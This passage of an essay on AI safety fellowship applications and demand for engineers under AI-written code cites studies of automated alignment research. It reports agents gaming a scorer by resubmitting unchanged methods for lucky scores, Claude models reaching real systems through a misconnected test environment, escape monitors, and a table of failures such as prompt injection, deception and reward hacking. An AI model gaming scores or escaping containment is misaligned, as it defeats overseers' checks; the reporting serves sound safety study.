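Repeat applicants may also have learned how to fill in the form, which would raise their chances without making them better researchers. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, so its data can't distinguish these explanations. The writer recommends recording which earlier round they applied to and whether a stream ranked them then. MATS could also grade their old applications with the new formula. If the same people's scores had risen from 1.5 to 2.0, they would have improved, at least by that measure. MATS would need to ask another question to learn whether they had improved through self-study, a job or a different fellowship.

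#### What to change before applying again

How to prepare for a second application depends on where the first one failed. Research counts for half of MATS's score on the empirical track, so an engineer who was rejected at stage 2 would probably gain more from a replication than from another programming course. Someone who reached stage 3 but was not offered a place may already be good enough, and might do better by applying to different streams.

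Most applicants can't easily tell whether they only just missed a place or need much more training. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* objects that many organisations send both groups the same letter. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* proposes at least two letters, each with suitable next steps. Programmes that already score their applicants could do this with almost no extra work. Separate letters might save someone who missed by one place from spending 38 weeks on exercises they don't need.

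Applying to more streams does not seem to help much. In MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, people who applied to more streams did better, but mostly because they were stronger applicants. The number of streams made little difference after adjusting for their scores. Applicants whose text a detector flagged as AI-written did slightly worse, though the link was weak.

Luck plays a part too. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how its writer got into the autumn 2026 programme with no machine-learning experience on their CV. Eight of the nine streams they applied to had rejected them, and so had Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship. It advises others to apply even if they don't feel qualified, and to write a few good stream applications instead of many. People who followed the same advice and were rejected are less likely to write about it.

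### Should more people apply?

Free exercises reach people whom the programmes leave out. An engineer in Manila can do the same work as a participant in London without a visa, five weeks' leave or contacts in the field. Selectors also make mistakes. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, so the difference between those accepted and rejected can be small. The field loses good people needlessly if they give up after one rejection.

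Machine-learning skills are also useful outside AI safety. Deco reasoned that the fundamentals would help him in any machine-learning job. One reply to the applicant who couldn't get a fellowship suggested building skills outside the field and returning later. This is sensible advice for engineers, since employers have trouble finding people with experience of large systems, and engineers can get that experience in ordinary software jobs while being paid.

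But more preparation doesn't create more places. When a returning applicant wins a place, someone else usually loses it, and the field gains only by how much better the returning applicant is. If 1,000 people each spend 376 hours on ARENA's exercises, together they do about 200 years of full-time work, a third of what the field's 600 or so technical staff do in a year.

Jacob's *Lateral Workshop applications* reports more than 700 applications for a three-day workshop for professionals moving into AI safety. The organisers expanded it and still rejected most applicants, including some they had wanted to accept. A three-day workshop can't offer anyone a career, so the number of applications suggests that experienced people also have few places to go.

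Applying widely improves the odds, but less than it seems to. Someone with a 6% chance at each of five programmes would have a 27% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent. But the programmes look for similar things, so a weakness that leads one programme to reject an applicant will often lead the others to do the same. The true figure for a typical applicant is probably well below that.

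The objection is therefore strongest against long preparation for one fellowship. It is much weaker against a few weeks of trial study, or against publishing a tool or replication that other researchers can use even if its author never gets a place. People who encourage newcomers to apply should also tell them the acceptance rate, and programmes could help by telling rejected applicants how close they came.

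## Demand for engineers when AI writes most of the code

Andy Jones's 2021 appeal assumed that people would write the code for safety experiments. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before it launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. An engineer who starts ARENA's exercises this autumn and takes 38 weeks to finish them will be looking for work after the models have improved again.

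### What the 80% measures

The figure is the share of lines merged into Anthropic's production code that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this measure as conservative, because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and other programs generate some of the remaining lines. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more by also counting scripts and experimental code. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported a spokesperson's estimate of 70–90%.

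AI can write most of the code without doing most of the work, since an engineer can spend a morning finding a fault and fix it by changing one line. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

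Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, and outsiders can't check these figures.

### If coding becomes ten times faster

In this invented example, a safety experiment takes 100 hours of people's time. They spend 60 hours writing code and 40 hours on judgement and checking, which includes choosing the question, designing the experiment, testing the code and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes six hours:

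100 ÷ (6 + 40) = 2.17

The project becomes about 2.2 times faster, and judgement and checking now take 87% of the time. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times faster. The parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

The gain is smaller if people need longer to check code they didn't write. Ten extra hours of checking would bring the total to 56 hours, and the project would be only 1.8 times faster. The same reasoning casts some doubt on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which would have required AI to speed up at least three-quarters of their work.

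The effect on jobs depends on who can do the other 40 hours. Suppose three engineers do only the coding and two researchers do everything else, and each works 40 hours a week. Before the change, they finish two projects a week. Afterwards, the researchers still have time for only two projects a week, which now need just 12 hours of coding, so the organisation needs at most one engineer. If all five people can do every part of the work, they can finish more than four projects a week (200 ÷ 46 = 4.3). The organisation then has a good reason to keep them all, as long as it has enough worthwhile projects.

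Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as its staff merged more code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for each hour the employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. They build tools for monitoring the agents instead.

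### Automated research on ten safety failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how much safety research Claude could do by itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of small language models. The lead researcher, Chen Yueh-Han, did the work as an Anthropic fellow.

The team chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure:

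| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
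| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to another model for approval. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result on a shared forum and tried again. The rules banned agents from using test questions or copying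 the behaviour of a stronger model.

The score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed. Improving from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the team combined their scores with a geometric mean, so agents couldn't do well by improving on only one test. With two tests, a method that closed 90% of one gap and 40% of the other would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, while one that closed 90% of the first and none of the second would score zero.

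The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

#### The comparison with 28 researchers

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

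In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a version of the paper with a more cautious title, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) explain why they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents submitted roughly 150 methods and saw a score after each. The best of 150 scores is also likely to include some luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of three points, the winner would look about eight points better than it was.

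Anthropic presents the result as evidence for dividing the work so that agents find promising methods and people refine them. Its summary reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is an average across six researchers, and Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The difference in cost is harder to dispute. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours each would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. These figures exclude the cost of the GPUs and of the people who designed the experiment.

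Human ideas didn't help the agents much either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. But the agents still depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique.

People also had to set up the competition by choosing and validating the tests, keeping the hidden ones out of the agents' reach, and building the scorer and the monitors. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. Building such an environment is ordinary safety engineering, and doing it badly would have made the agents' results worthless.

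### The same model on open research questions

Agents powered by the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that its data has changed. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and GPUs for experiments. The original researchers then graded the papers the agents wrote.

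The agents did all the engineering the research required, although the team had to patch one bug in the software running them. The agents fixed crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original researchers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with reasonable hypotheses but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. In the persona project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. In the other project, the agent tried several ways of detecting changed data and none worked. It concluded that no working method existed, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called "a huge leap".

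Other AI models reviewed the drafts and found many of the same problems. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that model also ran weak experiments and produced nothing new.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Some of the team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. But the problems were so basic that harsh reviewing probably doesn't explain them.

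In another experiment, described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own research questions and produced five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers roughly good enough for a workshop but low in novelty. Nobody had checked how closely the AI reviewers' ratings match those of human reviewers.

The models' judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and had Claude suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. When the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore already be useful as a second opinion on an experiment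 that is going badly.

Checking work may be harder to automate than coding. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that some safety research is so hard to judge that people and agents could both miss the same serious error. A company might then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. Chen's agents avoided much of this danger because their tests measured success directly, but many of the most important safety questions have no good test.

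### Why senior engineers gain more

The hiring managers and research leads whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 thought that AI tools helped senior engineers much more than juniors. A senior engineer notices when AI-written code is badly designed and has the model correct it. A junior often accepts the code and keeps building on it until somebody has to rewrite it all. The interviewees expected demand to fall within two to five years for junior technical staff who mainly carry out other people's plans. Labs admitted to MATS that AI would largely replace Iterators' skills in a few years.

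Part of this may already be out of date. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, a junior engineer who accepts Claude's code without checking it now does less damage. But well-written code can still implement a flawed experiment, for instance by leaving crashed runs out of an average.

Anthropic's own hiring has moved in the direction the interviewees predicted. Juniors fell from 27% of its new technical hires in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026, according to Astera's *В Anthropic доля начинающих технических специалистов снизилась до 9%*, a Russian report on the company's employment study. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026) reports that staff are also spending more time in meetings.

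Juniors' share of Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, but the technical workforce was still growing. If it grew by more than half, Anthropic employed more juniors at the end than at the start. The company's researchers say they can't establish that AI caused the change, because the business was growing and its priorities were changing at the same time. The figures cover all technical staff, so hiring for safety may have been different.

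### Three views of future demand

#### Fewer engineers

The case for fewer engineers is that organisations won't pay people to do what an agent does for $4 an hour. Software engineers who only implement other people's designs, like the three in the example above, are most at risk. A small non-profit that once needed a researcher and two engineers might manage with a researcher and some agents.

The main objection is that safety teams have far more ideas than they can test. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on an earlier Anthropic experiment, says that a lack of human researchers was holding back alignment progress. If each experiment needs less labour, the same staff can run more of them, but this helps only while the team can check the results and still has experiments worth running. A team whose senior researchers are already fully occupied may gain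 little from twice as many results to read.

Job adverts are inconclusive evidence of demand for engineers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's in early March. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, and at Anthropic it had grown from 17% to 31% in a year. When a company advertises more sales jobs, research's share of its adverts can fall even if the number of research jobs doesn't. Adverts also don't show how many people a company hires, since one advert may lead to ten hires or none.

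#### The same number with different skills

On the second view, organisations keep hiring engineers but want them to direct and check agents. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, made a similar argument in February when he explained why Anthropic still hired developers. He said that somebody has to instruct the models, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build, and that "great engineers are more important than ever" (Willison, 2026). Cherny's product depends on companies believing that engineers and agents work well together, but agents do few of the tasks he listed well by themselves.

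This view is more reassuring for experienced engineers than for newcomers, because people usually develop judgement by doing junior work under somebody who corrects them. If agents do that work, employers save money now but may have fewer senior engineers in ten years. Fellowships could replace some of the lost practice if they require fellows to explain and defend their decisions as well as produce a paper.

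It also assumes that people will stay better than AI at judgement. If Claude keeps getting better at choosing next steps, the skills employers want now could become less scarce too.

#### More engineers for security and infrastructure

The third view is that capable agents create engineering problems of their own. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security because it thought its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also switched to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

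That is more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted at Anthropic, and these people came from ordinary product teams. Their work shows how much of AI security depends on general software skills. The effort reduced the number of accounts that could access the models' weights, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.

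But the move was temporary. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic also used engineers it already employed, so the move is better evidence of an urgent need than of a lasting increase in jobs.

Other problems have lasted longer. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged the faulty ones, but people had to decide what to do about each, and they couldn't keep up. The company froze changes for about a month to rebuild the system, and found problems in over 10% of the environments it was using. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

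Evaluations also need better engineering. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests, because an outside organisation's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic had been relying largely on the lack of a connection to contain the models. It now wants several layers of protection, including a program that monitors each run and stops it if a model tries to escape.

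Agents also put more load on infrastructure. GitHub handled about one billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was handling 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

Agents can do some of this extra work too. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's service, and the engineer supervising it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also calculated that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. Engineers would still have had to find the rest, which were presumably harder to spot.

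Security and infrastructure therefore look like the safest specialisms for an experienced software engineer. They look less safe for people without that experience, because a mistake in a security system can do so much damage that employers will hesitate to give beginners the work.

### Coding tests and courses

Employers are also changing how they test engineers. In October 2026 Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, announced that he had stopped giving candidates coding interviews. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews*, he stopped because Claude now does such exercises better than people, so he can no longer learn much about a candidate from the results. He hasn't settled on a replacement, but for now he looks through CVs and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking.

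Rieseberg was describing his own practice, not a company-wide policy. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026), he has led engineering on Claude's website and the Claude Code desktop app, so he hires for products rather than safety research. A prototype is also easier to fake than a supervised test, because an interviewer can't tell from the finished program whether the candidate or the model made the good decisions.

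Longer tasks may work better than short interviews. For performance engineers, who make programs run faster, Anthropic has used a take-home test in which candidates work on an existing system in their own editor. They originally had four hours, which Anthropic later cut to two. The company thinks a longer test is closer to the real job than a 50-minute interview, and says another advantage is that the test still works when candidates use AI.

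Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* reports that all the company's engineers now spend most of their day directing teams of agents. Elicit, which began as the research assistant that Ought was building in 2022, has rebuilt its interviews to match, but still wants to know whether candidates understand the code. MATS had another reason to reconsider coding tests, because its CodeSignal scores had not predicted how mentors would rate fellows.

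Courses face a similar problem, since a learner could have Claude complete most of ARENA's exercises and learn very little. Writing a network by hand still helps prepare learners to check one, but they also need practice checking code they didn't write. A study group could have a model build a small evaluation, give each member a copy with a different hidden fault, and see who finds theirs before trusting the result.
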